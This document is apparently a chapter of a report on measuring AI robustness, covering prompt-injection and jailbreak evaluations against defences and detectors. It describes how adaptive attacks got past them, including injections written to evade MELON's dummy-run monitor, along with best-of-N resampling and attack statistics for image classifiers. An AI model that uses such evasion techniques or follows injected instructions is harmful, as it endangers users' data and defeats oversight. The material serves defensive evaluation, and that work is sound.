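| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The other five defences did no better. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. In the comparison of defence training described earlier, Meta SecAlign reduced the share of tasks an agent completed by only about one point. Its reported attack success rate was 2%, but the search raised it to 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attack made the model perform a different task from the one requested with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

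Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacking model knew how the defence worked. On Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, the search reached a 76% success rate without this information. Given the details, the attacking model wrote injections that took effect in the real run but not in the dummy run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

PIGuard was the most resistant defence in the table, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. A detector that blocks so much ordinary text will also block some attacks by accident. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' remaining resistance would last if someone adjusted them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

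The base model also makes a large difference. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break these combinations of model and defence too, but they did not test this. It is plausible, because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results vary a good deal between runs.

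### What an unlimited budget shows

Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacker unlimited computing power. A success under those conditions shows that a defense can be broken, but not that a typical attacker would break it. For example, when the search attacked a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant would not. A breakable detector can still stop people who copy known attacks from the internet, and Nasr and colleagues accept detectors as a useful but limited layer of defense.

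In this case, though, an attacker would probably not need much funding to succeed. In scenarios where the search succeeded, it took a median of 14 queries against Spotlighting, one more than with no defence, and even PIGuard raised the median only to 46. An attacker with a copy of the system could make that many attempts in an afternoon.

The twelve results also do not cover defences in which the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside material. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attack would be bound to fail in most of their scenarios, since an email, for example, can hardly add a step to a plan that is already final. But such an agent can only do tasks whose steps are known in advance, so it could summarise today's mail but not carry out whatever the mail asks for. An assessor testing such a defence should choose scenarios in which the agent's next step depends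 on what it reads.

### Skilled people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's tool calls as it worked and revise their text. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison exaggerates the human advantage, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the only three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. People and the search are therefore closer than the overall success rates suggest, and a thorough test needs both.

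The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence in such a contest. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, and the rate was higher with Spotlighting for four of the six models tested. It is more likely that the people who attempted the two versions differed in skill or effort than that Spotlighting helps attackers. The participants also did not know that a defence might be in place, so the contest may have understated what informed attackers could do. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give their human testers full details of the defences.

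Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. When Gray Swan, which tests models for leading developers, opened its public arena in September 2024, contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. In October 2026 it launched a prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. If nobody wins a challenge, the model may be robust, or there may have been few capable entrants. A contest report should therefore state how many skilled people tried and for how long.

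### Jailbreak results for recent Claude models

Franco tested three Claude models, seeing only their answers. An attack on a request counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful. In the tree-search attack, an attacking model explored several rewordings of a request at once and dropped the weak ones. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model reworded each request once, without seeing any response.

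| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst on both attacks. But Franco had switched to a newer attacking model before testing it, so part of the difference may come from a better attacker. The large gap under persuasion is still a good reason to test new versions from scratch, although we can't tell from it how much the model itself changed.

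Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in the tree search mostly because it more often gave no answer. Among prompts that got an answer, the search broke the two models at nearly the same rate, 9.7% and 10.1%. Declining to reply is a legitimate protection, but an assessor also needs to know how often the model declines harmless requests.

### Prompt injection results for Fable 5.1

A system card is a developer's own report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives results for both fixed and trained attackers. The fixed test is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It contains 1,804 injections, written by contestants in public competitions and chosen because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of single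 attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer.

The other tests used attackers that software or professional testers had developed on earlier Claude models or on the test scenarios themselves. Each attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use (operating a graphical screen), and ten in the browser. Some runs added "probes", which check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

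| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser, with probes and a check on actions | 0% | 0 of 110 |

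The stronger attacker broke nearly every coding scenario, even with the probes running, although the fixed benchmark alone suggests that injections are almost no longer a problem for this model. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically favourable to the attacker, which practised on the same 40 scenarios and had many attempts at each. That is a fair criticism of the 56.87% figure, but the earlier attacker was also at a disadvantage, because Gray Swan had trained it against older Claude models and did not adapt it to Fable 5.1.

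The coding results also describe more than one model. If a classifier suspects dangerous cybersecurity content, the older Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of the requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This does not show that Fable 5.1 alone is immune, since the classifier may have passed it the easier cases. The combined system is what matters to a user, and its safeguard against one kind of misuse seems to have made another kind of attack easier.

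Anthropic also measured how often the models helped with permitted coding requests, including sensitive security tasks. Without the extra safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of permitted ones. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests, 83.6%, but helped with 99.7% of permitted ones.

These figures should not be applied to other models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

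### Why results from different tests cannot be ranked together

Two success rates are comparable only if the goals, attackers, number of attempts, safeguards and rules for success are the same. Changing only the rules for success can change how models rank. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) put the same 250 prompts to seven small open-weight models and scored the same answers in different ways. When a judge model counted any answer with at least some harmful content, Llama 3.1 had a success rate of 18.4%, the second lowest of the seven. When only fully harmful answers counted, its rate was 0.4%, the lowest. When any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted, its rate was 40.8%, the highest.

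Much of that last figure came from punctuation, because the rule recognised refusals only if they contained straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals had curly ones. Removing these 49 lowers its rate from 40.8% to 21.2%. The judge model is not a reliable standard either, because nobody has yet validated it against human ratings. The study therefore does not establish which of the seven models is most robust, but it shows that a ranking means little unless the scoring rule is reported with it.

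A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. The system card for Fable 5.1 lists 4.8% for the same model. By then the reported test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests. Comparing the old 2.0% for Opus 5 with the new 1.0% for Fable 5.1 suggests a twofold improvement, but the figures in the newer card show a nearly fivefold one.

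Comparisons across companies are also uneven because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their blocking classifiers on, but tested other developers' models as publicly available, with or without similar protection. Contests can also bias a benchmark against participating models, because contestants tailor their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore left participating models out of its comparison.

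Even a 0% attack success rate depends on the attacker. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, all 200 injection attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment. On a graphical screen, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Fable 5.1, by contrast, was far more vulnerable in coding. The strongest coding attacker in the September tests was new, so these results do not show that Claude models became worse at resisting injections in code.

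A company choosing a model for the email assistant would therefore learn little from comparing two system cards. It should test both models in its own mail system, with the safeguards it intends to use, and give the same attackers the same number of attempts at the same goals. It should test each model with attacks developed specifically against that model as well as attacks used on both, because otherwise the comparison will make the model the attackers practised on look worse than it is.

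## Turning attack results into probabilities and costs

Attack tests produce counts, such as 540 surviving pictures out of 1,000 or 31 broken scenarios out of 40. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed and how much the attack would cost. The arithmetic for converting counts into those figures is mostly simple, but its assumptions often fail.

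### How precise is a success rate?

The road-sign classifier kept 54% accuracy under its three attacks combined. If the 1,000 pictures are a random sample of the signs it will meet, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.54 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{1000}} = 0.54 \pm 0.031.$$

The same attacks on all such signs would therefore probably leave between 50.9% and 57.1% accuracy. This interval accounts for chance in which pictures were sampled, but not for a better attack. The verifier certified 41%, plus or minus 3.0 points, so robust accuracy on signs of this kind lies between about 38% and 57%. Testing more pictures would narrow both intervals but would not close the gap between the certified 41% and the 54% measured under attack.

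The $n$ in the formula has to count independent cases. In Anthropic's coding test of Fable 5.1, the earlier attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, and 9.26% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. Attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so treating all 8,000 as independent gives a margin of 0.6 percentage points, which is too small for a company with different coding tasks. That company should treat the test as 40 cases. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of them, or 77.5%, and an interval suited to small samples runs from about 62% to 88%.

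### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts would stop only 37% of such attackers.

A test with no successes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the test can't rule out a success rate $p$ as high as about 0.3%, since $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$ at that rate, meaning that such a test would still occur 5% of the time. The next 1,000 attempts would then have a 95% chance of at least one success. This is the worst case the test can't rule out, not a forecast. An assessor who had considered every rate equally likely before the test would put the chance at about 50%. To lower the worst case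 for the next 1,000 attempts to 5%, the tester would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

Real attempts are seldom independent with a constant success rate. Some requests are much easier to break than others, which makes plain repetition less effective than the formula predicts. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on 10 requests out of 100 and never on the other 90, the average rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on each request will break only 10% of them, not the 63% the formula gives. The Fable 5.1 test had this pattern. If the success rate had been 9.26% per attempt in every scenario, 200 attempts on each would almost certainly have broken all 40, but nine were never broken.

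If the attacker learns from failures, the formula errs in the other direction and underestimates the chance of success. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points for the next attempt. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is then 73%, compared with 5% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%. A tester who stopped after ten attempts would have about a 95% chance of seeing no successes.

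### What best-of-many sampling found

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that makes small random changes to the form of a request, such as its capitalisation, and resubmits it until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. The attack does not learn from earlier attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked each one once, unchanged. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 altered versions and on 78% within 10,000. The 159 requests varied in how easy they were to break. If they had all been equally easy, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would have meant over 99% after 1,000.

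Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate $s_N$ after $N$ attempts with $-\log s_N = aN^{-b}$. From the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were too low for the models that attackers eventually broke most often. The models they tested are now old, but the shape of the curve is still useful for planning a test.

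Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar curve from the differences between requests. They give each request its own fixed chance of success and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. A tester who has measured $s_n$ after $n$ attempts can then predict

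$$s_N \approx 1 - (1 - s_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ comes from how unevenly the successes fall across requests. If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should break 84%. With a standard error of 0.05 on $\alpha$, the 95% interval runs from 80% to 87%. But this interval treats the 60% as exact. If it came from 159 requests meant to represent a larger set, it would itself be uncertain by about eight points.

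Feng and colleagues tested the method on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. When they used 100 attempts to predict the results of 1,000, they were off by 1.66 points on average. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request that fails 100 times will never succeed. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did better than random alteration on the first attempt but worse by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 75.2% of requests, compared with 92.6% for random alteration.

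Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the shape of the curve. In Biroli's model, very hard requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies, so the remaining requests succeed faster as attempts increase. The model has five fitted parameters, and data from up to 100 altered prompts were enough to predict results at 10,000 for small open models. If Biroli is right, the usual forecasts underestimate attack success at large budgets, which would fit the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues reported. None of these curves applies to an attacker who uses one failure to improve the next attempt.

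### When the judge is wrong

An automated judge usually decides which attempts count as successes. If the true success rate is $p$ and the judge catches a share $s$ of real successes but wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the reported rate is

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

If 2% of attacks truly succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures will flag 4.7% of answers (1.8% + 2.9%). Only 38% of the flagged answers are really harmful, because failures are so common that the 3% wrongly flagged outnumber the successes.

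Repeated sampling makes the error from false flags much worse. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but about 3% of its answers are wrongly flagged as harmful. If false flags are independent and the tester counts a request as broken at the first flag, 100 attempts per request would produce a reported attack success rate of about 95%.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, $p = (q-f)/(s-f)$, which recovers the 2%. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes in those error rates. If the tester believed that the judge wrongly flagged 4% of failures, the same 4.7% would give 0.9%, and at 5% the result would be negative.

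The error rates also depend on the attack and the model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. The answers came from four open-weight models under several attacks. People rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.) On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance on average, and they could be wrong even when they agreed.

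The comparison with a coin flip is a little unfair to the judges, because the study left out every answer that the first judge had passed as safe, including the obvious refusals. But success rates are calculated from flagged answers, so the judges' errors on those answers still affect published figures. In one comparison, best-of-many sampling looked like the strongest attack, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each success rate by the share of flags that were correct. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

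Judges also miss real successes. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) added harmless framing to answers that people had labelled, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This reversed the verdicts of language-model judges 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the judge. Gao recommends reporting the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real successes it catches) on a human-labelled sample alongside any published success rate.

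Hughes and colleagues had people review every flagged answer, so false flags should have inflated their rates very little. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, forecast the rate a judge will report. For random alteration on a Llama model, that rate was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another after the same 1,000 attempts.

### Survival analysis of attacks

Medicine and engineering have long used survival analysis to study the time until a patient dies or a part fails. Applied to attacks, it can handle a success rate that changes from one attempt to the next, as well as tests that end before any attempt succeeds. Its central quantity is the hazard $h(t)$, the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. The chance that the model is still unbroken after $t$ attempts is

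$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(u)\big).$$

For the learning attacker above, the hazard was $0.001t$, and $S(50)$ was 27%.

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 100 scenarios and breaks 20. The budget then allows another ten attempts on only 50 of the 80 survivors, and these break 10 more. Reporting 30 broken scenarios out of 100 would assume that the 30 survivors not tested further would have withstood all twenty attempts. Survival analysis counts them only for the ten attempts they faced, which gives $S(20) = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so an estimated 36% of scenarios would break within twenty attempts. This estimate holds only if the tester did not choose which scenarios to drop based on how close they were to breaking.

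Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied these methods to nine language models. After a model answered a question correctly, they sent up to eight follow-up messages to try to change its answer. An abrupt change of content from one message to the next greatly raised the hazard. A large total change over the conversation seemed to protect the model, but this may be an artefact, since only conversations that survive many turns can accumulate much change. A monitor built from the results gave a warning before the first wrong answer in 76% of failing conversations, and gave a false warning in 19% of those that never failed.

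In preliminary work, Topol (2026) proposes the same approach, survival analysis, for the time until a jailbreak succeeds, which is a different failure from a wrong answer under pressure (*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*). In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) look for a lower bound on how many answers a model will generate to a given prompt before an unsafe one appears.

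In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) measured how long image classifiers survive attack, in computing time. They call a model broken if finding an adversarial input costs less than improving the model. This standard is harsh because a developer pays for training once, while an attacker may have to pay for every input. Deeper networks survived slightly longer in their tests, but mainly because each run of a deeper network takes more time, so a longer survival time doesn't necessarily mean that a model is harder to fool.

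### Risk-compute curves

Two attacks that both take ten steps can require very different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures an attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. Running a language model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, and computing a gradient adds about $4NL$ more. A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations spent per request. The compute to 50% risk is the average number of operations per request at which that share reaches half.

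Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on ten models, using 200 harmful requests, up to ten steps per request and ten random seeds. One attack used gradients to choose a string of characters to add to the request. Another used a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure, and the third applied ready-made disguises. The table compares Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a variant that had extra safety training. Compute is in trillions of operations.

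| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, original | Compute to 50% risk, safety-trained | Broken in ten steps, original | Broken in ten steps, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Not reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting by a model | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made disguises | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |

The safety-trained variant resisted rewriting better than the original model did, but resisted gradient search much worse. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because its training used attacks in natural language, while gradient search produces strings unlike anything a person would write. Disguises were the cheapest way to break half of the requests on both models, and safety training raised the cost of doing so by only 16%. The cost also depended on the kind of harm, and for disguises used on the safety-trained variant it was about five times as high for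 harassment as for cybercrime.

Model size gave less protection than the curves suggest. The compute needed to reach 50% risk with gradient search rose twentyfold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from the extra compute needed to run it, as Meyers and colleagues found for deeper image networks. With ready-made disguises, the compute needed rose only by a factor of 2.8.

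The absolute figures need some caution because they seem to leave out most of the judge's computation. By the formula and text lengths in the paper, a single call to the judge should take about 32 trillion operations, which is more than several of the reported totals. "Not reached" means only that ten steps were too few, and the gradient attack that Nasr and colleagues describe runs for 500. The attackers also did not adapt to any defence.

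The measured costs are too low to deter anyone. The gradient attack took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for all 200 requests, which is at most ten cents per request at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A defence that works by raising the attacker's costs has to make the expected cost of a success exceed what the success is worth. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected cost of a success is $c/p$. At five cents per attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $5, which might discourage a spammer but not someone after a company's mailbox.

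### Rare failures over a large mix of inputs

A failure can be too rare to show up in a test and still be likely in use. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from small tests. They start from the probability that a given query produces the unwanted output. This can be above zero even if the model refuses every time the tester asks, and the tester can often compute it from the model's own word probabilities without waiting for a failure. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the pattern is roughly

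$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}.$$

Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability above $10^{-6}$ of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third for every tenfold increase in the number of queries, one query in 100,000 will have a probability above about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%. A test with 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure, but among 100,000 queries, one should cause a failure about once in 60 tries.

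Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. This accuracy is coarse but enough to distinguish a negligible risk from one that needs attention before release. The method assumes that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would break this assumption.

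*How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a tool that samples whole conversations from a defined distribution and computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of a catastrophic reply. In its most demanding setting, each question depends on how the conversation has gone so far. The bounds apply only to the chosen distribution, and any errors by the ChatGPT-based judge carry over into them.

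### Average case or worst case

An average over a realistic mix of inputs is the right measure when nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. A company can estimate how often its email assistant will leak something by accident by testing it on ordinary mail and multiplying the failure rate by the volume of mail. An average can also be a suitable measure when attackers copy a known attack, try it once and move on.

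The worst case is the right measure when an attacker can search for an attack that works and then reuse it. In the earlier claim about the email assistant, the attacker can rehearse 10,000 times and then send ten real emails. Suppose one rehearsal in 1,000 succeeds. At that average rate, the chance that at least one of the ten emails succeeds would be about 1%. But the attacker will send a text that has already worked, and Hughes and colleagues found that a successful prompt worked again about 20% of the time. At that rate, the chance would be about 89%.

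Robust accuracy is an average over inputs, with the worst case taken for each input. The road-sign figure of 54% therefore applies to an attacker who cannot choose which sign to attack. An attacker with that choice will pick one of the 460 signs that the classifier is known to misread.

A service with many attackers needs both measures. Suppose 1,000 people a month try to get a fraudulent message past a filter. If 950 copy known attacks and succeed 1% of the time, while the other 50 rehearse and succeed 89% of the time, the service should expect about 54 successful attacks a month, about 45 of them from people who rehearsed. If the service had tested only known attacks, it would have expected 10.

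## Deciding whether to trust a single prediction

The operator of a road-sign classifier with a robust accuracy of 54% can't tell from that figure whether the classifier will get the next picture right. The operator can add a check that scores each prediction and passes low-scoring ones to a person. The check helps against an attacker only if the change to the picture that causes an error doesn't also raise the score.

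### Confidence under attack

The simplest score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. It works well for detecting accidental errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks on unaltered pictures. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time.

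They then attacked the networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives the chance that a random clean picture scores higher than a random attacked one, so a useless score would get 0.5. The attacker did not know about any of these checks.

| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency under mild changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
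| Distance of hidden features from training data | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of hidden features under mild changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At the largest budget, the attacked picture had the higher confidence about 98% of the time. This happens because the attack maximises the cross-entropy loss. With two classes and confidence $q$ in the wrong one, that loss is $-\log(1-q)$, which is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, where the answer changes, and 4.6 at $q = 0.99$. An attack that keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed therefore raises the confidence in the wrong answer. Rejecting pictures with unusually high confidence would catch this attack, but the attacker could stop the search when the confidence reaches an ordinary level.

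The consistency score measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes to the picture, such as a slight blur or a rotation of two degrees. Kalita and Singh also tested it against an attacker who knew about the score and favored stable predictions when searching for adversarial pictures. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, an attack that did not account for the score fooled four of the networks on 98% of pictures, and clean pictures scored higher than attacked ones 81% of the time. When the attack included a moderate reward for stability, it still succeeded on 70% of pictures, and clean pictures scored higher 67% of the time.

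With a large reward, the ranking fell to 9%, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the answer. The network therefore still classified most of the "undetected" pictures as before, so the moderate setting is the more worrying result. Kalita and Singh did not try stronger attacks on the check and do not claim that it is robust.

### Nearest neighbours and hidden features

Another approach is to compare the prediction with the training data. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first discard outliers from each class, then compute

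$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}.$$

If a picture is at distance 3 from the nearest frog in the training data and 6 from the nearest truck, the trust score is 2 for the answer "frog" and 0.5 for "truck". On five small benchmark datasets with few features, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's confidence did. On digits and small photographs it gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result".

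Jiang and colleagues did not test the score under attack. In the example, an attack that changed the answer to "truck" without moving the picture closer to any truck would get a score of 0.5, and the check would catch it. But for photographs, they measured distances between hidden features, the values computed inside the network, which an attacker with the parameters can also change. The search that Tramèr and colleagues used to copy another picture's class scores could copy its hidden features instead.

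The third row of the table uses a related measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a picture's hidden features with those of the training pictures, allowing for how much those features normally vary. This check worked better on larger attacks, perhaps because they pushed the features further from those of the training pictures. An attacker who knew about the check could penalise that distance when searching for an adversarial picture.

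*TRUST* (Harikumar and Rana, 2025) judges a prediction from the network's hidden features without storing the training data. The method searches for a small change to the picture that makes the network almost certain of its existing answer, then measures the angle between the hidden features before and after the change. A small angle counts as a sign that the prediction is reliable. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.06% on all test pictures and 99.98% on the 40% rated most reliable.

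Harikumar and Rana tested the method on noisy and unfamiliar pictures, but not on attacked ones. It would probably do badly on those, because if an attack has made the network almost certain of a wrong answer, the search has little left to change and the picture gets a good score. The method also takes several seconds per picture, which is too slow for a moving car.

Methods for detecting adversarial inputs have a poor record against attackers who know how they work. Carlini and Wagner examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and broke them all by designing a loss function for each one. They concluded that the properties people had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial inputs were not intrinsic.

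### Estimating how vulnerable an input is

Another way to check a prediction is to estimate how easily an attacker could change it. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (Nayak, Rawal and colleagues, 2022) combines two measures: the distance to the decision boundary, estimated by attacking the picture, and how much the prediction depends on fine detail. The score is their harmonic mean, so a picture needs a good value on both to score well. A clustering program then divides the pictures into those to trust and those to send to a person.

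On CIFAR-10, between 12.4% and 36.2% of the pictures sent to a person were misclassified, depending on the network and the attack used to estimate distance. Using the distance alone gave 8.6% to 32.7%. The combination therefore helped, but reviewers would still spend most of their effort on correct predictions. The highest figures came from an adversarially trained network, probably in part because such networks make more mistakes to begin with.

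This study did not test attacks on the score itself, and distance to the boundary has the same weakness as confidence. An attack can push a picture so far into the wrong class that its distance from the boundary makes the wrong prediction look safe.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, trained a detector to predict which unaltered pictures are easy to attack. They trained it using three networks and a one-step attack, then tested it on a fourth network with projected gradient descent. They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged pictures that are easy to attack with the share of easy-to-attack pictures that the detector flags. When the task was to find CIFAR-10 pictures whose predicted class could be changed on all four networks by altering each pixel value by less than 0.03 (about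 8/255), the detector scored 0.777, against 0.754 for the better of two confidence measures.

An operator would rather know which pictures are hard to attack. In identifying pictures that needed a change of more than 0.10 on all four networks, the detector scored only 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.233 on CIFAR-100, and confidence did even worse. The tests included no attacks on the detector itself, and it rates pictures before anyone has altered them. It is more useful for choosing pictures to test or train on than for deciding whether to trust one a stranger has uploaded.

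### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it is to detect adversarial inputs than to classify them correctly. A detector is robust on a picture $x$ at distance $d$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance $d$. Anyone with such a detector and unlimited computing power can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same picture at distance $d/2$.

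Suppose an attacker moves a picture $x$ by at most $d/2$ to get $\hat{x}$, which the classifier receives. The classifier first runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier gives the detector's label. Otherwise it searches all pictures within $d/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and gives the detector's label for that picture.

1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $d$ of $x$.
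2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $d/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$.
3. Any picture $x'$ that the search finds is within $d/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so it is at most $d/2 + d/2 = d$ from $x$. Since the detector accepts $x'$, its label is correct.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $d/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $d$. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within $d/2$ of it. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $d$, the point halfway between the original and the altered picture is within $d/2$ of both, and the classifier labels it correctly. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the classifier must give it the same label as the halfway point, so the label is correct. But the detector also rejects unaltered pictures on which the classifier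 is not robust, so its clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

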